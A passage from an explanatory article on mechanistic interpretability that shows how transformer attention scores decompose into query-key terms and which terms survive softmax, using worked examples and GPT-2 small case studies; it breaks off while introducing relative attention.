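# Splitting an Attention Score into Query-Key Terms, and When One Term Decides the Attention Probabilities

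## What an attention head computes

A transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, holds text as a row of vectors, one per position. Attention heads are the small, repeated units that carry information from one position to another. For a given position, a head computes a number, the attention score, for every position it can draw from, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, the attention probabilities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, can read these probabilities directly from a running model. Explaining them is harder, because each score reduces a comparison between two vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries to one number. One approach is to write both vectors as sums of recognisable parts, measure how much each pairing of parts adds to the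 score, and check whether a single pairing is enough to explain the probabilities.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because of its size, splits "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into 14 tokens. "Mary" is at position 2, "John" is at positions 4 and 10, and the final "to" is at position 14. The model predicts the next token at every position, and the sensible prediction at position 14 is "Mary".

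Each token enters the model as a vector of 768 numbers, its embedding, to which GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the position. The vectors then pass through 12 layers. A layer has two halves: an attention layer with 12 heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Neither half overwrites the vector it reads. Each adds its own output to that vector, and the running total at a position is the residual stream. For position $i$ at the input of layer $\ell$,

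$$x_i^{(\ell)} = e_i + \sum_{m<\ell}\left(a_i^{(m)} + f_i^{(m)}\right),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding (position included), $a_i^{(m)}$ the output of the attention layer in layer $m$, and $f_i^{(m)}$ the output of its MLP.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis of small transformers on this sum in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever an early layer adds available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it. Li and Subramani (2026) still use this description as a working assumption in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, their study of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models.

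The attention output can be split further, into one output per head. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and show that the result equals the sum of the separate head outputs. So a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small receives, biases aside, a sum of 119 vectors: a token embedding, a position embedding, 9 MLP outputs and 108 head outputs.

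The 768 individual entries are a poor guide to what the vector contains. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically but the entries would be completely different. An analyst who wants meaningful parts needs some other basis for choosing them.

### From two vectors to an attention probability

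Take one head, a position $i$ that receives information and a position $j$ that might supply it. The head has two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The first turns the vector at the receiving position into a query, the second turns the vector at the supplying position into a key:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j.$$

Queries and keys are much shorter than the residual stream, 64 entries against 768 in GPT-2 small. The attention score is their dot product, divided by the square root of their length:

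$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

Many papers call this number an attention logit. Vaswani and colleagues give a statistical reason for the division. If the entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$, so with 64 entries a typical product has a magnitude of around 8. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ brings it back to around 1. They suspected that without the division, large products would push the next step into a range where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

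Before that step comes the causal mask. A language model has to predict each token from the ones before it, so position $i$ may draw only on itself and earlier positions. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im})}.$$

Masked positions get an attention probability of exactly zero, and the probabilities at the other positions sum to 1. In an invented example, a head at the final "to" gives "Mary" a score of 4, the first "John" 2, the second "John" 1, and each of the other eleven tokens 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and eleven 1s, which sum to 75.7. "Mary" therefore gets a probability of 0.72, the first "John" 0.10, the second 0.04, and the other eleven tokens together 0.15. If the other tokens' scores rose, the probability on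 "Mary" would fall even if its own score stayed at 4.

Two more learned matrices finish the job. $W_V$ turns the vector at each position into a value, the head averages the values using the attention probabilities as weights, and $W_O$ maps the average back to the full width of the residual stream:

$$h_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_V x_j.$$

The head adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

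### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues observe that these four matrices have two separable functions. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the attention probabilities, and therefore where the head attends, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all attention probabilities, then run again with those probabilities held fixed. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring normalization, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

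This separation visibly limits what small models can do. In a one-layer model, a head that raises the chance of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the chance of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the words "in" and "at" affect how strongly the head attends back to "keep", not what it copies from there.

A head computes its attention scores using only its query and key weights, so explaining why it attends where it does doesn't require its value and output weights. The value and output weights of *earlier* heads still matter, because $x_i$ and $x_j$ already contain what those heads copied.

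### The QK matrix

Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score removes both of them:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

$W_{QK}$ is the QK matrix. Papers that store the weights transposed write it as $W_Q W_K^\top$. In GPT-2 small it is a 768 by 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because the queries and keys have only 64 entries each. Most directions in the residual stream therefore have no effect on a given head's scores. The score is also bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is fixed, which lets an analyst expand it into terms.

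The matrix can itself supply parts. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into paired directions, ordered by strength:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{r=1}^{d_{\text{head}}}\sigma_r\,u_r v_r^\top.$$

Each $u_r$ is a direction on the query side, each $v_r$ is its partner on the key side, and the singular value $\sigma_r \ge 0$ is the weight the head gives to the product of $x_i$'s component along $u_r$ and $x_j$'s component along $v_r$. The score goes up when both components are large and have the same sign. The $u_r$ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v_r$, but Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *SVD-Attention* that the two sets of directions are generally different. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) study the same decomposition in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* and write the QK matrix as $\Omega$.

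In real models, queries and keys often include a learned constant, or bias, which the formula can absorb if every input vector is given an extra entry equal to 1. Most transformers also normalize the residual stream before it enters a head. Elhage and colleagues show that in the version GPT-2 uses, every step of this normalization is a fixed operation that can be folded into the neighbouring weights, except division by the spread of the vector's entries. The divisor is a single number per position, so it scales all the parts at that position equally, and the input remains a sum.

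GPT-2 encodes position by adding position vectors to the residual stream, where they count as one more part. Many newer models, including the Llama family, instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. Sanyal and colleagues show that the score then also depends on the distance between the two positions, so the head has a separate matrix for each distance. For any particular pair of positions, the score is still bilinear and the matrix's rank is still at most $d_{\text{head}}$, but an analyst can no longer study one matrix and draw conclusions for every distance.

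### The indirect object task

The sentence about Mary and John comes from a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls indirect object identification. Two names appear, one of them appears again as the giver, and the model should predict the other name. Wang and colleagues filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured GPT-2 small's logit difference, which is the correct name's score before the output softmax minus the repeated name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them, and its average probability was 49%.

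*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for the model, 79.7%, probably because it counts an answer as right only when the correct name beats every other token as well. The paper uses the task because the answer is a single token and the prompts vary along controlled dimensions, which also explains why experiments on newer models keep using it. Li and Subramani include it among their six tasks.

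Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in GPT-2 small. Three of them, the Name Mover Heads, write the answer. At the last position, these heads attend to the correct name with an average probability of 0.59, and they copy whatever name they attend to. To test the copying separately, the researchers took the residual stream at a name token and applied only a head's value and output weights, as if the head had attended entirely to that token. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. It is therefore fairly clear what these heads do with "Mary" once they attend to it, but this doesn't explain why they attend to it.

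### Ablation

Researchers use ablation to test whether a piece of a model matters: they remove it and see what changes. The piece can be a layer, a head, a neuron or a single direction in a vector. The network needs some value in its place, so removing a piece always means replacing it. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the average value over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the value from another, randomly chosen input.

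The choice of replacement value matters. Wang and colleagues call zero arbitrary because later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant, and zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments. They instead used means taken over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but discards the information about who is repeated. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm the replacement does by giving later layers false or inconsistent information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that hurts performance least. For the median component on the indirect object task, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage measured by those two methods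 came from the replacement value. Li and Subramani, however, reached the same conclusions when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with means.

A small ablation effect is also ambiguous. The three Name Mover Heads copy names in the intact model, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, other heads took over the copying and the logit difference dropped by only 5%.

### Which property caused the attention?

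The Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" with a probability of 0.59. This could be because "Mary" is a name, because it occurs only once, because it comes early in the sentence, or because something in the vector at the final "to" reduces attention to "John". The probability alone doesn't show which of these reasons apply.

Wang and colleagues found four earlier heads that write into the queries of the Name Mover Heads and push attention away from the first "John". These heads carry two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from a sentence with random names in the same places, which scrambles the first signal, lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the order of "Mary" and the first "John", which reverses the second signal, lowered it to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. Position evidently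 matters more than identity. But the logit difference measures the model's output, which is computed later than the attention score, and testing each guess about a signal required a different set of altered sentences.

Without such experiments, an explanation can be circular. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Their earlier method for tracing computations held attention probabilities fixed, and it could show only that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". They wanted to know why it attended to that token and not another. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, attribute this difficulty to the dot product,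 which returns one number that doesn't show how the two tokens interact. When a head attends strongly to a token, the practical question is which property of the token at the query position, together with which property of the token at the key position, made the score high.

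## Expanding one attention score into query-key terms

Because the attention score is linear in each of its two input vectors, an analyst who can write those vectors as sums can write the score as a sum too. Suppose the vector at the query position is a sum of parts $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and the vector at the key position is a sum of parts $r_1, r_2, \dots$:

$$x_i=\sum_m p_m,\qquad x_j=\sum_n r_n.$$

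Putting both sums into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij}=\sum_m\sum_n t_{mn},\qquad t_{mn}=\frac{p_m^\top W_{QK}\,r_n}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The same step turns (3 + 4)(5 + 6) into 15 + 18 + 20 + 24. Each $t_{mn}$ is a query-key term, the contribution to the score from one query-side part paired with one key-side part. The terms form a table with a row for each query-side part and a column for each key-side part, and they add up exactly to the score. A negative term lowers the score.

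Elhage and colleagues used this expansion on models with two attention layers and no MLPs. The input to a second-layer head in these models is the token embedding plus the outputs of the first-layer heads, so with 12 heads per layer, the query and key sides each have 13 parts and the table has 169 entries. A first-layer head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attended to, so they could also split any term involving that head into terms for those individual tokens.

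An analyst can compute these terms without building the large QK matrix. The analyst runs the model once, saves the parts at both positions, multiplies each query-side part by $W_Q$ and each key-side part by $W_K$, and takes dot products between the resulting short vectors. Comparing the sum of the table with the score the model computed helps catch bugs.

### A worked example

Take vectors with only two entries, and a head whose QK matrix, once divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, is the identity matrix. With the scaling included in this way, each term is simply the dot product of its two parts. The vector at the query position has the parts $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$. There are three key positions, each with a part $c$ and a part $d$:

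| Key-side part | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | (6, 8) | (0, 8) | (0.5, 8) |
| $d$ | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

Two parts on each side make four terms per key position:

| Term | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ with $c$ | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| $a$ with $d$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| $b$ with $c$ | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| $b$ with $d$ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
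| **Score** | **14.0** | **9.0** | **8.5** |

Taking the dot product of the full query and key vectors gives the same scores. At position 1, for instance, the query vector (1, 1) and the key vector (6.5, 7.5) have the dot product 14. Softmax turns the three scores into attention probabilities of about 0.989, 0.007 and 0.004. The term pairing $b$ with $c$ is the largest at every position, but it doesn't affect the probabilities because it is always 8.0, and softmax cancels anything that is the same at all key positions.

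### How many terms a real head has

Researchers usually number GPT-2 small's layers from 0, so "layer 10" is the eleventh layer. A head there reads the outputs of 120 earlier heads and 10 MLPs, plus the token and position embeddings. That makes 132 parts on both the query and key sides, and 132 × 132 = 17,424 terms for one pair of positions. The final "to" in the sentence about Mary and John can attend to 14 positions, so its row of attention probabilities depends on about 244,000 terms. The count of 132 is approximate because it leaves out biases, such as the constant vector that each attention layer adds separately from its heads' outputs.

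*Copy Suppression* (2023) splits attention scores this way for head 7 in layer 10, a head that mostly makes the model less likely to repeat words already in the text. It splits both the query side and the key side into the outputs of the model's components. The paper expands the difference between two scores, one for each name in the sentence. The same algebra applies because the difference between two key-side vectors is itself a vector and can take the place of $x_j$.

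An analyst can also split only one side and leave the other whole, which is the same as summing each row or each column of the table. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this in its circuit-tracing method, ACC++, but splits each part on the chosen side further, along the head's singular directions. For a layer-10 head with 64 directions, that would give 132 × 64 = 8,448 contributions per key position. These also add up exactly to the score, because anything outside the 64 directions doesn't affect it.

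### Normalization

So far the parts have gone straight into the head. In a real model the vector first passes through a normalization step, which in GPT-2 is

$$\text{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\bar x}{\sigma(x)}+\beta.$$

Layer normalization subtracts the mean $\bar x$ of the vector's entries, divides by their spread $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight in $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant $\beta$. Only the division makes the score harder to split into terms, because the spread depends on all the parts that sum to $x$.

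The usual solution is to take the spread that the model computed for the whole vector and divide every part by that number:

$$\hat p_m=\gamma\odot\frac{p_m-\bar p_m}{\sigma(x_i)}.$$

The normalized parts, plus $\beta$, then add up to exactly what the head reads. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating model, states the convention that each normalization layer recomputes its mean as usual but keeps its denominator at the value it had on the input under study. This leaves the model's output on that input unchanged.

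If each part were divided by its *own* spread, the normalized parts would no longer add up to the normalized whole. For example, under a simplified normalization that divides a vector by its length, the parts (3, 0) and (0, 4) sum to (3, 4), which has length 5 and normalizes to (0.6, 0.8). Normalizing the parts separately gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which sum to (1, 1). Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, deliberately normalize separately. They compute scores between pairs of learned features from the weights alone, without running the model on text, so they have no complete vector whose spread they could use. They acknowledge that the model normalizes differently. Their scores indicate which pairs of features tend to raise a head's attention score, but they don't add up to the score for any actual pair of tokens.

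For one pair of positions, every term between two normalized parts contains the same factor $1/(\sigma(x_i)\,\sigma(x_j))$, so the division can't change which of these terms is larger. It can change which is larger when the terms come from different key positions, because the spread $\sigma(x_j)$ differs between them. The same key-side part produces a smaller term where the other parts make the spread larger. Elhage and colleagues describe normalization as a variable reweighting of the terms, and they warn that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare. They would have preferred batch normalization, which uses a fixed mean and variance after training, so it can be absorbed completely into the neighbouring weights.

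Holding the spread fixed is harmless when the analyst is only accounting for a score the model has already computed. It can mislead when the analyst uses the table to predict what would happen without some part. In the example with lengths, suppose (3, 0) is removed. If the divisor is held at 5, the remaining part stays at (0, 0.8). The real model would normalize again and get (0, 1), which makes every term involving the remaining part 25% larger.

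How much this matters in practice depends on the measurement. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) points out that each component affects almost every later component through the divisor. The study removed normalization from GPT-2 models by training them further. This reduced the error of direct logit attribution, a method that splits the model's output scores among its components, from 50% to 0%, though that error concerns output scores rather than attention scores. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, did not improve, although researchers had expected it to. *Copy Suppression* tests attention scores more directly by adding multiples of an earlier head's output to the query of later heads. The scores follow the same trend whether or not the normalization is frozen.

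*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) proposes avoiding the problem by studying a GPT-2 without normalization layers instead of the original. The expansion would then need no frozen divisor, but the results would describe a fine-tuned network, and showing that they also hold for the original would take separate work.

### Biases

With biases, the query and key are $q_i=W_Qx_i+b_Q$ and $k_j=W_Kx_j+b_K$. Expanding the score gives the old terms plus three new kinds: the query bias with each key-side part, each query-side part with the key bias, and the two biases with each other. These add one row and one column to the table. The constant $\beta$ from the normalization can go into the same row and column, because it is part of the head's input at every position, whatever the text.

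Each term in the extra row pairs the query bias with a key-side part, so it makes the head favour certain keys whatever the query token is. The extra column usually matters less. Without rotary encoding, the key bias adds the same amount to the score at every key position, and softmax cancels it.

How much the biases matter varies between heads. *Copy Suppression* found that the query and key biases had little effect on the score difference between the two names, and it drops them from its main formulas. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a similar prompt about an "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues saw the constant on the query side interact with general name-related features on the key side. They interpret this as a general tendency of those heads to attend to names. Dropping the constant's row would have left out part of the explanation for why the heads attend to "Sue".

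### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2's position vectors have their own row and column in the table. Rotary encoding offers no such separation. It divides the query and the key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Different pairs rotate at different speeds. If the arrows for one pair have lengths $|q|$ and $|k|$ and start at angles $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$, that pair adds

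$$|q|\,|k|\cos\bigl(\phi_q-\phi_k+\theta\,(i-j)\bigr)$$

to the unscaled score, where $\theta$ is the rotation per position.

In a model with rotary encoding, each query-key term depends on the distance $i-j$, as the full score does, because the rotation applies to each part of a query or key just as it applies to the whole vector. Suppose a query-side part and a key-side part both produce the vector (1, 0), and the rotation is 30 degrees per position. Their term, before scaling, is 1 at distance 0, 0 at distance 3 and −1 at distance 6. The same two parts can raise or lower the score depending on the distance, so it makes little sense to report how strongly they match without giving it.

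*Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) makes a related criticism of the design itself. An arrow's length can indicate whether a feature is present, while its starting angle shifts the distance at which the match is strongest. The query and the key each have both a length and an angle, so each mixes content with position. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that rotary encoding adds positional information that isn't in the residual stream, and say their method can be extended to handle it. Their explanation of the "Aunt Sally" prompt leaves position out, although a head choosing among several titled names should presumably prefer the most recent one.

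### One matrix for every distance

Having a separate matrix for every distance is inconvenient for anyone who wants to study a head through its QK matrix. Franco and colleagues show that both the rotation and the biases can be moved into the inputs. They use the pseudoinverse $W_Q^{+}$, a matrix that takes any query and returns an input vector that would produce it, so that $W_QW_Q^{+}$ is the identity. If $R_i$ is the rotation at position $i$, the modified inputs are

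$$\tilde x_i=W_Q^{+}R_i\,(W_Qx_i+b_Q),\qquad \tilde y_j=W_K^{+}R_j\,(W_Kx_j+b_K).$$

Multiplying $\tilde x_i$ by $W_Q$ gives $R_i(W_Qx_i+b_Q)$, which is exactly the rotated query, and the key works the same way. The score is then

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\tilde x_i^\top W_{QK}\,\tilde y_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

with the same $W_{QK}$ at every distance. All of these steps preserve sums. A part $p_m$ becomes $W_Q^{+}R_iW_Q\,p_m$, the bias becomes one extra part $W_Q^{+}R_i\,b_Q$, and the table of terms still adds up to the score. Pythia, a family of language models that has both biases and rotary encoding, shows why the order of operations matters: the rotation acts on the key bias as well, so the terms involving it vary with distance and softmax no longer cancels them.

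The derivation requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to have full rank and, in practice, to be well-conditioned. If a matrix shrank some direction almost to zero, its pseudoinverse would greatly magnify that direction, along with any rounding errors. Franco and colleagues checked the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. It was below 1,000 in every case and usually far lower.

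One singular value decomposition per head is enough, whereas their earlier method needed a separate matrix for each distance. The dependence on distance is now in the vectors instead of the matrix. The same layer output becomes a different vector at each position, so its component along a fixed singular direction also changes with position.

### Reconstruction error

The outputs of earlier layers add up to the head's input because the model adds them. Learned features are not guaranteed to add up to it. They usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to approximate a model's vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) was an early paper to split attention scores into terms for pairs of such features. It did so in Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the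 board game Othello.

The approximation is never perfect. To keep the sum exact, Kamath and colleagues write the vector as

$$x=\sum_f z_f v_f+b+\varepsilon,$$

where $z_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ on this input, $v_f$ its direction, $b$ a constant and $\varepsilon$ the error, defined as whatever is left over. The error then gets its own row and column in the table. It doesn't take a large error on each side to leave a noticeable gap. If the features supply 90% of what a head reads at the query position and 90% of what it reads at the key position, and everything points the same way, pairs of features account for only 81% of the score. The other 19% involves an error vector that nobody can interpret.

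Kamath and colleagues considered three ways of getting features and chose autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer, because the other two let errors build up from layer to layer until the error terms dominated the explanation.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) puts an error term in the weights instead. It splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into sums of rank-one matrices, so that a term in the attention score pairs a piece of $W_Q$ with a piece of $W_K$. A leftover matrix, the original minus the sum of the pieces, makes the split exact. Running the model without any of the leftovers raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.71 to 2.72. The original model needed the last 18% of its training compute to improve by that much. Keeping only the pieces that mattered for the token at hand raised the loss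 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how strict the selection was.

### Exact for any choice of parts

An exact sum is easy to get because a leftover term can always make up the difference. One could take any vector, such as the embedding of an unrelated word, as the first part of $x_i$ and $x_i$ minus that vector as the second, and the terms in the table would still add up exactly to the attention score.

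The worked example shows how much the choice matters. The query vector there is (1, 1), which is the sum of $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$, but also of $a'=(2,-1)$ and $b'=(-1,2)$. With the key side left whole, the two splits give:

| Query-side part | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=(1,0)$ | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $b=(0,1)$ | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| $a'=(2,-1)$ | 5.5 | −7.5 | −7.0 |
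| $b'=(-1,2)$ | 8.5 | 16.5 | 15.5 |

Rows $a$ and $b$ add up to 14.0, 9.0 and 8.5, and so do rows $a'$ and $b'$. In the original split, $a$ favours position 1 and $b$ is nearly equal across positions. In the other split, two large contributions have opposing effects, and $b'$ strongly favours position 2. The head, its inputs and its scores are the same in both cases. The size of a term therefore depends partly on how the analyst divided the vectors, and so does any ranking of terms by size.

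*Copy Suppression* tested the idea that the head in layer 10 attends to a name because earlier heads have already begun to predict it. The paper split the output of each of two Name Mover Heads exactly into a piece along the direction that raises the model's prediction of the correct name and a piece perpendicular to it. If the idea fully explained the attention, the piece along the name's direction should have made nearly all of each head's contribution to the attention score. For both heads, the perpendicular piece contributed slightly more, and the paper leaves open what that piece represents.

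## Which differences between terms survive softmax

Even with the parts fixed, the largest term in the table can have no influence on where a head attends. Suppose every score in one query's row goes up by the same number $c$. Each exponential becomes $e^c$ times larger, their total does too, and the factor drops out:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c}\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}=A_{ij}.$$

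The number $c$ can differ from one query to the next. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, prove that a query's attention probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores. A score of 14 can therefore give a position a high or low probability, depending on the query's scores at the other positions.

### Contrasts

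Write $t_{mn}(j)$ for the value of a term at key position $j$. Its contrast between positions $j$ and $k$ is $t_{mn}(j)-t_{mn}(k)$, and a term can affect the attention probabilities only through its contrasts. In the worked example, position 1 beats the other two positions by these amounts:

| Term | Position 1 over 2 | Position 1 over 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ with $c$ | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| $a$ with $d$ | 0.0 | 0.5 |
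| $b$ with $c$ | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $b$ with $d$ | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| **Score** | **5.0** | **5.5** |

The term pairing $b$ with $c$ has contrasts that are all zero, so deleting it changes the scores from 14.0, 9.0 and 8.5 to 6.0, 1.0 and 0.5 but leaves the probabilities exactly the same. The term pairing $a$ with $c$ is smaller, but it determines which position gets the highest probability. Position 1 gets 0.989 with all four terms and 0.993 with this term alone. Without this term, position 1 drops to 0.212 and position 2 has the highest probability, 0.576.

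In real models too, the larger term can have the smaller effect on attention probabilities. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) splits changes in attention scores into a query term and a key term. Over the full context, the query term was between 0.63 and 1.63 times the size of the key term, depending on the model and the set of concepts. Removing the key term always changed the attention distribution more than removing the query term did, by a factor of 3 to 7 in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

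### Log-odds and products

The ratio of two attention probabilities has a simple form, because both have the same softmax denominator. Taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}}=s_{ij}-s_{ik}=\sum_{m,n}\bigl(t_{mn}(j)-t_{mn}(k)\bigr).$$

The left side is the log-odds of position $j$ against position $k$, and the contrasts add up to it exactly. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product. In the worked example, the odds of position 1 against position 2 are $e^{5}\approx 148$ to 1. The term that pairs $a$ with $c$ multiplies the odds by $e^{6}\approx 403$, the term that pairs $b$ with $d$ multiplies them by $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$, and the other two multiply them by 1.

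The same step works for the probabilities themselves:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\prod_{m,n}e^{t_{mn}(j)}}{\sum_{k}\prod_{m,n}e^{t_{mn}(k)}}.$$

Each term supplies one positive factor per key position. The head multiplies the factors at each position and then rescales the products so that they sum to 1.

A contrast of 1 always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the other terms. With two positions, it raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.98 only to 0.993. Log-odds are therefore easier to divide among terms than probabilities, which require a further choice, such as the order in which to add the terms.

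### Position and content as factors

The product form is especially useful when one group of terms depends on a token's position and another on its content. In GPT-2's first layer, the head's input at each key position is a token embedding plus a position embedding. So for a fixed query, the score splits into a content term and a position term, and the attention probability is proportional to a content factor times a position factor.

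In an invented example, a head's position factor is 1 for the current token and halves with each step back. Its content factor is 8 for names and 1 for all other tokens. With three tokens and a name two steps back, the products of the two factors are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the name gets a probability of 0.57. With five tokens and the name four steps back, its product is only 0.5 and its probability is 0.21, although its content factor is still 8. In a real model the two factors don't separate perfectly, because content and position both affect the normalization divisor.

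*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) adds a factor of this kind to vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. The model computes one extra number $b_k$ from each token's own vector and adds it to that token's score for every query. Softmax turns this number into a gate, $e^{b_k}$, which multiplies the token's weight before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. A gate of zero would remove the token. After further training, the learned numbers roughly tracked the average score each token received across queries, more closely in deeper layers. The models keep most of their accuracy when they skip tokens with small gates.

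This gate differs from the constant $c$, which cancels in softmax because a query adds it equally to the scores of all keys. The gate adds the same number to one key's score for every query, which changes how that key compares with the others, so its effect survives softmax.

### Which bias terms cancel

Without rotary encoding, the key bias cancels in softmax because no term containing it depends on $x_j$, so it adds the same amount to every key's score. The query bias doesn't cancel because it contributes $b_Q\cdot(W_Kx_j)$, before scaling, which generally differs between keys. Menary and colleagues leave biases out of their theory without losing generality, because a constant direction in the query-side input can reproduce the query-bias term.

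Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, checked the algebra by replacing biases in trained models with random numbers between −5 and 5. They used versions of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, trained for text classification. Replacing every key bias left accuracy unchanged on all three tasks. Replacing the query biases instead cut accuracy from 96% to 70% on one task and from 91% to 41% on another. The drop confirms that the query bias survives softmax, but it is little evidence of how much the learned biases contribute, since random values of that size may themselves reduce accuracy.

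Many transformers have an attention sink, meaning that they give a large share of attention to the first position whatever the text. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, computed the term $b_Q\cdot(W_Kx_j)$ in GPT-2 small at every position in 300 texts of 40 tokens each. Because softmax is shift-invariant, they could subtract the smallest value in each row to make heads and texts comparable. The term was far larger at position 1 than elsewhere. They trace this to the first position vector, which has a few very large entries after the first MLP processes it, in the dimensions where the query bias has the most effect on the score.

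Across eight of the model's twelve layers, tokens in the second half of the text gave position 1 an average attention probability of 0.563. Setting all query biases to zero reduced this to 0.251. Equal attention to all permitted positions would give only about 0.034, so other terms must also favour position 1. Replacing the first position vector with the second reduced the average to 0.017.

With rotary encoding, the key bias also survives softmax. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) derives the difference between the scores of two objects at positions $a$ and $b$. One term in this difference is the query's dot product with $(R_a-R_b)\,b_K$, where $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the rotations at the two positions. This term doesn't depend on which object is at which position. If it is large enough, the head gives the same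 position the higher score even after the objects swap places.

### Relative attention

With $n$ permitted positions, each term has $n-1$ contrasts for the position under study. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, replace them with a single number, relative attention, which is the position's score minus the mean score of the competing keys:

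$$r_{ij}=s_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}s_{ik}.$$

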